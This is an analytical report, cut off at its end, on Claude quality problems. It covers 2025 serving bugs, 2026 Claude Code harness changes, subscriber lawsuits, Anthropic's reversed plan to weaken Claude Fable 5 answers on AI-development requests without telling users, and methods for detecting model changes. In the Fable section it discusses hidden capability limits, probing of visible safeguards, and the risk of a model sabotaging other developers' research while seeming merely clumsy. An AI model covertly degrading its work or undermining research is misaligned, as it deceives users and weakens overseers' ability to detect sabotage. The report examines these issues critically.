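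The misrouting also affected some users much more than others because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and the system chose a server afresh for each message, about 15% of 20-message sessions would include a misrouted message, and hardly any would include more than two. If the first choice held for the whole session, only 0.8% of sessions would be affected, but all 20 messages in them would be misrouted. In the worst hour, nearly one session in six would have been affected this way. The real system was somewhere between these two cases.

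Sticky routing explains why users disagreed about whether Claude had got worse. It also means that an outsider trying to detect such a fault has to start many separate sessions, because sending more messages in one session adds little.

Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and through Google's Vertex AI, where it stayed below 0.0004%. A company that sent the same prompts to Anthropic and to Vertex AI on 31 August, in enough separate sessions, might have found a difference between two services that were supposed to provide the same model, but it couldn't have told whether the weights, the chips or the routing caused it.

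Anthropic was also too optimistic about the repair in its early notice. It dated the fault from 5 August to 4 September and called the incident resolved. In the postmortem, Anthropic says it deployed the fix on 4 September but finished rolling it out to its own platform only by 16 September. Some users may therefore have kept encountering the fault after Anthropic declared it over.

### Stray characters and missing words

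The second fault was the easiest for users to recognise. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English could contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September. Willison mentions an earlier notice about a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1. That was probably the same fault, since according to the postmortem the corruption in those models lasted from 25 to 28 August.

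The third fault was much harder to find. Before Claude draws its next token, the software keeps only the most likely candidates, typically enough for their probabilities to add up to 0.99 or 0.999. Claude's models calculate these probabilities in a 16-bit format, which stores only two or three significant digits. The TPUs work natively in a more precise 32-bit format, so the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list.

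In a hypothetical case, the best candidate has a probability of 0.3015, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.3008. If one step sets a cutoff at the exact figure and another compares the rounded figure with it, the candidate falls just below the cutoff and the software discards it.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed tokens disappearing and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it deployed what it thought was a proper repair and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used an approximation that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. The approximation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

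Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug, and added that model to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also switched to an exact calculation. This slightly changed the models' behaviour under the same names, and Anthropic warned that in rare cases customers might benefit from adjusting their sampling settings.

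### Three changes to Claude Code

In 2026 the problems came from the harness. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a programmer who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in March would have found nothing wrong, even though the same model was giving worse results in Claude Code. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building similar tools.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed by lowering the default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from high to medium. The model had launched there in February, and some users found that it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced "slightly lower intelligence" but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it helped users get more out of their usage limits.

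Anthropic says it explained the reason for the change in a message inside Claude Code, but press accounts called the change quiet, and *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered accusations that the company lacked transparency. If the message appeared when the default changed, the change was not strictly silent. But users can easily dismiss a message, and "medium effort" means little to someone who doesn't know how high effort affected their results. Anthropic later added notices at startup and a more visible effort control, which suggests that many people had missed the point of the first message.

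Most users stayed on medium even then. They may have been content with it, or may not have connected the setting with the answers that disappointed them. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April after hearing from more customers, and called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff". By late April, the default for the newer Opus 4.7 was even higher.

The second change was a bug in Claude Code's rule for clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so its reasons for making an edit or running a command remain available on later turns. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a temporary store, or *cache*, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation each turn. The text drops out of the cache after a period of inactivity, and clearing the old reasoning leaves less to reprocess when the session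 resumes.

The program was supposed to discard earlier reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

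Each time the bug removed part of a conversation, the conversation no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process it again at the full rate. Anthropic believes this is why some people reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

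The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it may appear, and it doesn't show that everyone's code got 3% worse that week. Anthropic doesn't name the test, give the number of trials or say whether it means 3% of the score or three percentage points. Anyone who checks many lines of a prompt on many tests will also find some drops by chance. But both models got worse, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and the instruction was easy to remove, so Anthropic had good reason to act on the result.

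These dates also help explain why users had such trouble pinning down the decline. From 26 March to 7 April, someone who returned to an old session on the default setting got less thinking from the model and also hit a bug that discarded its earlier thinking. A colleague who had set the effort to high and always started new sessions would have noticed neither problem. Nolan's report on the backlash came out on 14 April, after Anthropic had restored the default and fixed the bug but before it added the length limit. A reader who tried to confirm the complaints that day might well have found Claude Code working normally.

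### Why staff and tests missed the problems

In both episodes, users began complaining weeks before Anthropic could explain the problems. Users reported problems from early August 2025, but the company didn't open an investigation until late that month. In 2026, it began looking into complaints in early March. Both times, it found the first reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. That is a fair excuse, since there are always some users who say a chatbot has become worse.

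Anthropic says its 2025 tests missed the decline in Claude's quality partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only whether the finished program runs gives Claude full marks even if it had to go back and remove a stray character, but the user has still seen a bizarre error and paid for the extra tokens.

Privacy rules, though worth having, also slowed the search. They limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially ones that customers haven't submitted as feedback, so staff often couldn't look at the answers people were complaining about. Engineers also failed to connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to traffic balancing, because the change seemed routine.

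In 2026 many Anthropic staff used internal versions of Claude Code that differed from the one customers had, and an internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug difficult to reproduce. The bug was also hard to reproduce in the public version, because an unrelated change to the display of Claude's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which are common when programmers take breaks but rare in automated tests. The bug went undetected in human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

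Anthropic's staff apparently had no warning of the caching bug until users reported it, whereas OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was off about GPT-4o before its release. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

The most helpful reports described specific symptoms, such as a Thai word in an English answer or a session that lost track of its work after a break. "Claude got dumber" was often true but gave engineers nothing to look for. With the caching bug, the program itself added an instruction to each request to drop old reasoning, so in principle a skilled user could have seen it by recording the traffic leaving their own computer. The faults of 2025 were on Anthropic's servers, which users could not inspect.

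### What Anthropic promised to change

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Anthropic says that during the 2026 failures it could confirm "immediately" that its API and serving systems were unaffected, which it could not have done the previous August. The new checks may explain this improvement. But they evidently didn't cover Claude Code as customers used it, with its own defaults, prompt and memory rules, so Anthropic again relied on complaints to discover the problems.

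The second set of promises deals mainly with that gap. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and would keep removing lines one at a time to see what each one does. It would give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and roll them out gradually. Anthropic also planned to let its automated code reviewer see more of the surrounding code. When it tried this on the caching bug, Opus 4.7 found the mistake and Opus 4.6 did not, although one bug is weak evidence of how many others the reviewer would catch.

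Outsiders can check almost none of this. They can see whether Anthropic posts on @ClaudeDevs, the X account it created to explain product decisions, and in the matching GitHub threads, but not whether an engineer ran the full set of tests before editing a prompt.

Most software companies use gradual rollouts to limit the damage from a bad change. But like A/B tests, gradual rollouts give some users different behaviour from others for a while, and differences of that kind made the 2025 reports so hard to interpret. A dated public notice at the start of each rollout would help a lot, but Anthropic's list of promises doesn't include one.

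### What counts as degrading a model

Many users suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. In 2025 the company wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Nolan reports a similar denial from a spokesperson in April 2026. Later that month, Anthropic wrote more broadly in its second postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models." A few paragraphs later, it describes lowering the default effort after its own tests showed this would slightly reduce intelligence.

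These statements are consistent if "our models" means the weights and the systems that run them. On that reading, the default effort is a product setting, and anyone who wanted high effort could restore it with a short command. To the users who complained, Claude was whatever answered when they opened the program. In that sense, Anthropic did intentionally make Claude a little worse for everyone who left the settings alone, though it did so openly and for a reason that many of these users might have accepted.

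Anthropic's narrower meaning is defensible, but it's a poor answer to people who wanted to know why their tool had got worse. It also fits badly with something the company wrote in 2025. When it replaced the faulty approximation with an exact calculation, it accepted a small loss of efficiency because "model quality is non-negotiable". Six months later it did negotiate. That is reasonable in itself, since nobody wants to wait ten minutes for Claude to rename a variable, but a company that makes such trades shouldn't suggest that it never does. (Anthropic's later decision to limit Claude Fable 5 invisibly on some requests strained the claim much further.)

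Outsiders can't tell from the change whether the motive was really speed, because less thinking both shortens users' waits and lowers Anthropic's computing costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports speculation that the company was short of computing power. The best evidence for Anthropic's account is that it reversed the cut within five weeks and then chose an even higher default for Opus 4.7, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to reduce thinking. Its denial about server load still rests on the company's word.

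Anthropic also claimed in its 2025 postmortem that the problems users reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone", but it lacked the evidence to show this. It could not read most of the conversations behind those reports, and it never established whether one of the three bugs had affected Sonnet 4 at all. It could fairly have said that it had found three bugs that explained many of the complaints.

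### The subscribers' lawsuits

A subscriber has filed a proposed class action against Anthropic in federal court in California, according to *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 27 July 2026). The subscriber alleges that Anthropic reduced paying customers' access to Claude and made backend decisions that lowered its quality, and that it owes them for the service they lost.

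Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes what is apparently the same suit in more detail. The plaintiff, Isabelo Pascual, proposes a class of people who bought subscriptions directly from Anthropic between 4 March and 6 May 2026. He bases his complaint on the problems Anthropic had acknowledged, including weaker reasoning, lost context and allowances that ran out too fast. He adds that from 26 March, Anthropic counted weekday peak-hour use more heavily against customers' five-hour limits.

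The caching bug appeared the same day. A subscriber who suddenly ran out of allowance that week could have been affected by the new peak-hour rule, the bug or both, and had no easy way to tell. Under the rule, Anthropic rationed Claude by time of day, but it did so by limiting how much people could use it, which is compatible with the company's claim that it never lowers quality because of the time of day.

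Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April. On 6 May it raised the limits and dropped the peak-hour rule, but according to the complaint it gave no refunds for the earlier period. The reset helped subscribers who had used up their allowance but did almost nothing for those who had given up on Claude Code in March.

The suit may be part of *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation* (No. 3:26-cv-07699), but Shopifreaks gives no case number to confirm this. It is also unclear how Anthropic has answered the complaint in court and what stage the case has reached.

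A separate case, *Kahn v. Anthropic*, has got further. It concerns Max plans costing $100 and $200 a month, which Anthropic advertised as offering "5x or 20x more usage". The plaintiffs say the weekly caps were not five or 20 times higher. On 6 November 2026 the judge partly granted and partly denied Anthropic's motion to dismiss, according to Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that claims for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract can proceed. Anthropic had pointed to explanations elsewhere on its website, but the judge found them too far from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case at this stage.

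That ruling is about advertised quantities, so it doesn't decide whether a company may lower a default or owes anything for a bug. It does suggest that a disclosure in the wrong place may not protect a company, which could matter if Anthropic defends its changes to Claude Code by pointing to a changelog. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already answered criticism this way before it published the second postmortem.

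Lawsuits like these may also discourage companies from disclosing faults. Pascual's complaint draws on Anthropic's own disclosures, and he would have had much less to cite if the company had published nothing. But if his case reaches the evidence-gathering stage, his lawyers could ask for the internal tests and messages behind the March default. Those records could show whether Anthropic was trying to shorten users' waits or save computing power, which users can't determine from Claude's answers.

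## Claude Fable 5's invisible limits on AI development requests

Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 made Claude worse, either by mistake or as a tradeoff for speed. In June the company announced that it would deliberately weaken some answers from a new model, Claude Fable 5, without telling users when it did so. It abandoned the policy within two days.

### One set of weights under two names

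On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Most of Fable 5's restrictions were visible. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation* (training one model on another's output). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic promised in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that users "will be informed whenever this occurs".

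Fable 5 handled requests aimed at developing frontier language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage from the card, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The examples of such requests were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), building the infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning.

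Some press reports confused the two policies. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, although the rerouting was visible, and Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* makes a similar mistake. Both articles also imply that researchers discovered the hidden limits by using the model, but critics had read about them in the card.

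Anthropic named three methods for limiting the answers. *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights, often an add-on, and leaves the rest alone. Anthropic introduced the list with "such as", so it is unclear which methods it used. All three can leave the model's original weights unchanged, so Anthropic's promise to keep the weights behind a pinned version fixed would have given programmers little protection.

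Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". The share could be much larger within those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 0.1% of all requests, and the limits would affect about 30% of theirs. If they sent ten times the average, the limits would affect about 3% of their requests.

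### A public policy with unmarked answers

Anthropic disclosed the policy publicly, though on page 13 of a 319-page document, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out. But it didn't label the individual responses affected. Even a user who had read page 13 couldn't tell whether a poor answer about training software was one Anthropic had weakened, whether the model wasn't capable of a better one, or whether they had asked the question badly. ChatGPT had at least labeled some of the replies affected by its safety routing.

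Testing would not have helped most users, since a random sample of requests would hardly ever include one of the 0.03% that Anthropic estimated were affected. The notice may even have made things worse for them, because it gave anyone who worked on language models a reason to distrust normal answers.

The launch post was also slightly misleading. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in those sessions. The hidden limits weakened answers without causing a fallback, so that group included the affected sessions.

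### Slowing down other developers

Anthropic said it limited these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms". According to Mint, Anthropic later also cited national security, saying it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in frontier chips and language models.

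These are reasons to limit the answers but not to hide the limits, since a visible fallback also withholds Fable's help. Hiding the limits might slow a rival more, because a developer who sees a block can switch to another tool, while one who doesn't may keep building on a bad answer. Anthropic did not make this argument, and hidden limits would waste just as much of an innocent user's time. The card defined the restricted requests by subject, so a student and a hostile laboratory asking the same question could have received the same weakened answer.

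Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He expected AI to advance anyway and the imbalance of power to grow. This is a good reply to Anthropic's argument about the overall pace of AI development, but it is weaker against the worry about careless rivals, which would justify limiting them even if Anthropic carried on. However, that justification depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether it is.

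Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 "does not seem close" to replacing the company's research staff. This doesn't contradict the case for limits, since a model can greatly help a rival without replacing anyone, but it makes it harder to see why the danger was too urgent to wait for a visible safeguard.

### Probing and false positives

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the limits until it apologised for hiding them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement from @ClaudeDevs. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that this takes time to get right. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

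The argument for invisible limits has some merit. Visible fallbacks show an attacker roughly where the limit is, so the developer has to leave a safety margin and block more than it wants to, including some requests from honest users. If nobody can see the limit, the developer can set it much closer to the requests it worries about.

But Anthropic had accepted this drawback for cybersecurity and biology, where attackers also have strong reasons to probe the safeguards. In the card, it described its visible cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. It lacked the time to build such safeguards for AI development, but it had chosen the release date itself. On release day, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models and writes Interconnects, asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI development requests too, and two days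 later Anthropic was introducing one.

Hiding the limits was probably also least effective against the developers Anthropic most wanted to stop. A well-funded laboratory runs the code it gets and measures the results, so it would probably notice bad help sooner than a student.

The claim about false positives is hard to accept as it stands, because even if hidden limits affect fewer innocent people, each of them is worse off. Someone whose harmless question triggers a visible fallback gets Opus 4.8's best answer and knows it came from Opus 4.8. With a hidden limit, they would get an answer that Anthropic had made worse, under the name of a model that costs twice as much as Opus.

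Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim either. Users can't report a false positive they can't see, so hidden limits would have deprived Anthropic of that feedback. It had found faults in Claude Code that spring largely through user reports, and it still asks customers to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its safeguards.

### Trust, research and benchmarks

The strongest reactions came from people who might have been expected to sympathise with Anthropic, as well as from its usual critics. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it would greatly strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

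Lambert made a similar argument in more detail. He found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. But he found it unacceptable that Anthropic was less open about its limits on AI research, which made the policy look like an attempt to protect its lead. Outsiders can't tell from the policy whether that was the motive, because a company trying to protect its lead would limit much the same requests as one worried that rivals would be careless.

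Lambert also called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". "Misaligned" usually describes a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, but Fable 5 would have been doing what Anthropic wanted. Still, it makes little difference to the user whether the model or its developer decided to hold back.

The distinction matters more for Anthropic's own safety argument. In the card, Anthropic considers the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord. One safeguard it cites, but rates as weak, is that staff there would probably notice "clumsy or inexplicable actions". If Anthropic was deliberately making Claude clumsier on the same kind of work, those staff could easily have attributed behaviour that ought to alarm them to Anthropic's limits.

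Some critics feared that the limits would extend well beyond frontier development. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked about Claude "becoming a bit dumb" when asked for help with the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Nothing in the card suggests that the limits covered such work, but a researcher who got a disappointing answer could not rule out that the limits had caused it.

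The objection about benchmarks is strong. Understanding AI reports that critics worried academics would be unable to measure the model properly. A test of how well Fable 5 writes training software might have measured the weakened version and so underestimated what the same weights could do without the limits. Safety researchers want to track this kind of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on research tasks, so the limits on Fable presumably didn't affect METR's results. Academics without such access had to use Fable.

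Visible fallback also changes scores, but testers can account for it. Anthropic reports results for three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks that a model carries out in a command line:

| Model | Score | Trials that fell back to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | Not applicable |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | Not applicable |

Suppose Fable 5 matched the Mythos average in the 79.1% of trials without a fallback. The other trials must then have averaged about 70%, since

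$$0.791 \times 88 + 0.209 \times 70.3 \approx 84.3$$

That is well below what Opus 4.8 scored across all the tasks. Perhaps the flagged tasks were harder, or Opus did badly when it took over halfway through. Researchers can investigate this because Anthropic counted the fallbacks. If the limits had been hidden, they would have had only the 84.3% figure.

### The reversal of 10 and 11 June

The backlash began within hours of the release on Tuesday 9 June. By late Wednesday evening, Anthropic had announced that it would make the safeguards visible. It told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. @ClaudeDevs then said that, starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology, and that users would see this every time it happened.

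Anthropic had changed how it told people about the restriction, but still believed it should restrict these requests. Lambert gave the company credit for acting quickly, but thought it had not fully repaired the trust it had broken. Willison welcomed the restriction being visible, but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card. According to the changelog, the safeguards now trigger a fallback, and Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier version. Anthropic doesn't mention that users couldn't see the old safeguards, either in the changelog or in the section describing them, although the changelog links to a @ClaudeDevs post. The sentence that caused the outcry survives mainly in quotations. An auditor who read only the current card would know that Anthropic had replaced a safeguard,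 but not what had been wrong with it.

Users had little time to try the new behaviour. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June, after a US government export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September.

### Effects on the model itself

The revised card also discusses how the first safeguards may have affected Claude's welfare. Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that its models have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and it tracked two concerns while developing the limits.

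Early prototypes of the safeguards appeared to distress Mythos 5. They changed the model's capabilities while it was running and caused repeated failures of reasoning. The model's behaviour resembled what Anthropic had called "answer thrashing" in an earlier model. Anthropic then looked for signs of distress in the model's behaviour and internal activity. It says the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without safeguards.

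The other was whether the limits went against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch but doesn't say what they were. The model preferred the visible fallback that came later but still had some concerns about it.

These preferences are hard to weigh. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own accounts of itself and repeatedly asks for them to be checked against its internal states. The finding about the prototypes, which outsiders know only because Anthropic disclosed it, is useful even to someone who doubts that Claude can suffer, because it shows that holding back a model's ability can disrupt its reasoning in ways the developer didn't intend.

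### What users and programmers see now

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the current behaviour. When a classifier flags a message in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The menu then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation instead.

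The notice can still puzzle users, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memories, files and search results. Text that a user didn't write and may not have seen can therefore trigger a fallback.

In the API, Fable 5 blocks the request by default instead of switching models. It normally returns a category, such as `frontier_llm`, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Some refusals have no category, so a programmer can't always learn the reason. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

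Programmers can ask the API to retry a blocked request on another model. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the response is then annotated to show what happened. The annotation goes to the programmer's software, so someone using an app built on Fable 5 will learn about the switch only if the app passes the information on.

Visible limits let people test where the limits are, so Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for some blocked requests, even when Claude hasn't begun to answer. It does this for biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, and says the aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks. A user whose request it blocks by mistake also has to pay, but knows that the request was blocked.

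### The price in false positives

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Fable 5's visible filters were already very sensitive. On 10 June, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, although the same question soon got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

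These examples don't show how many more innocent requests Anthropic blocked by making the limits on AI development visible, because the protein question evidently had nothing to do with building language models and the biology filters had been visible from the start. The best evidence is Anthropic's statement that, as of September 2026, frontier model development was among the categories with the fewest false positives. If so, the company made the limits visible without blocking large numbers of innocent requests, and its original fear was probably exaggerated. But it gives no rate, and it may have needed the months since June to get false positives that low.

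The limits also still look fairly narrow. The help page lists training infrastructure, chip design and *kernels* (low-level routines that run on AI chips) for "certain non-standard chips". Biologists have had a much harder time. Anthropic updated its classifier in August but acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

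### The allegation about Claude Code

According to an allegation dated 30 July 2026, Claude Code switched models without marking the answers. If true, this would contradict Anthropic's promise in the June version of its help text, quoted by Constellation Research, which listed Claude Code among the products that show a notice and a label after every automatic switch.

The allegation deserves caution because ordinary events in Claude Code can look like an unmarked switch. A user may miss the notice of a switch during a long task and later find Opus answering, because the conversation stays on Opus after a switch. A change to the default effort level or the system prompt can also make the same model seem weaker, as many users had found that spring.

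A disappointing answer is therefore poor evidence for the claim. Much better evidence would be a saved session in which the user requested Fable, the returned data listed Opus as the model, and the screen showed no notice, especially if other people could reproduce it. But this could reveal only a switch to another model. It would not have revealed the hidden limits of June, because Fable was still answering and the returned data would have correctly listed it.

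### Fallback in Anthropic's later models

Anthropic has since extended fallback to several less powerful models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automatic switching is on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and that users can turn it off. For programmers, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists which models may take over a refused request:

| Model that refused | Permitted replacement |
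|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |

The list makes fallback more predictable, but the replacement model can still depend on the topic of the request. In the apps, flagged biology requests to Fable go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The rules for what triggers a switch also change between versions. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, its cybersecurity safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as before but now allow some searches for vulnerabilities. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on security tasks therefore has to record which model answered each question, or they may mistake a looser filter for a more capable model.

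Claude Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers. Programmers who want a second model to answer requests it refuses have to write that step themselves, so they decide which model takes over and whether to tell their users.

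## Detecting a changed model by sampling its answers

People outside a company can't inspect its servers, but they can ask a model questions and compare the answers with those from another time or provider. Since 2023, researchers have made such comparisons much cheaper and more sensitive. These comparisons now work well when a provider changes every answer, but much less well when it changes only a few.

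### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions through its API as separate snapshots, so the researchers already knew that the models differed and wanted to measure how much. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and gave them 100 sensitive questions that they were not supposed to answer directly and 50 easy programming problems.

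| Result | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programs that worked exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

On a fourth task, a set of 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. Many people had read the result as proof that GPT-4 had got worse, which some users had suspected for months. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed prime, while the June version nearly always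 guessed composite. In most cases neither version checked whether the number had divisors, although the March version often wrote as if it had.

Suppose a model calls 97.6% of numbers prime, whether or not they are. It will score 97.6% on a set of primes, 2.4% on a set of composites and 50% on an equal mixture. A model that calls 97.6% of numbers composite will score 2.4%, 97.6% and 50%. If a provider replaced the first model with the second, the score on the balanced set would stay at 50%, even though nearly every answer had changed. The one-sided set therefore happened to be excellent for detecting change, although a balanced set is the right one for judging ability.

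Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. Further training can change how a model responds to a certain prompt without removing its ability to do the task when asked differently. The programming result fits this account. The June version of GPT-4 put extra quotation marks around its code, and the automatic judge rejected programs that might have run without them. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) called the general problem "prompt sensitivity", meaning that a test may measure the wording of the prompt rather than anything intrinsic to the model.

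They concluded, correctly, that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. But these tests couldn't have shown whether GPT-4 had kept all its abilities. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

The distinction also doesn't help someone whose software has stopped working, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. A program that expects plain code will fail on code in quotation marks, however capable the model is. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

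### Comparing answers instead of scores

A test score throws away most of the information in an answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare the text itself. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the API under test, many times each. The *null hypothesis*, which the test tries to reject, is that for every prompt $x$ the two are equally likely to produce any given answer $y$:

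$$H_0:\quad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

Here $P$ is the reference and $Q$ is the API. To measure how far apart the two are, Gao and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which for one prompt is

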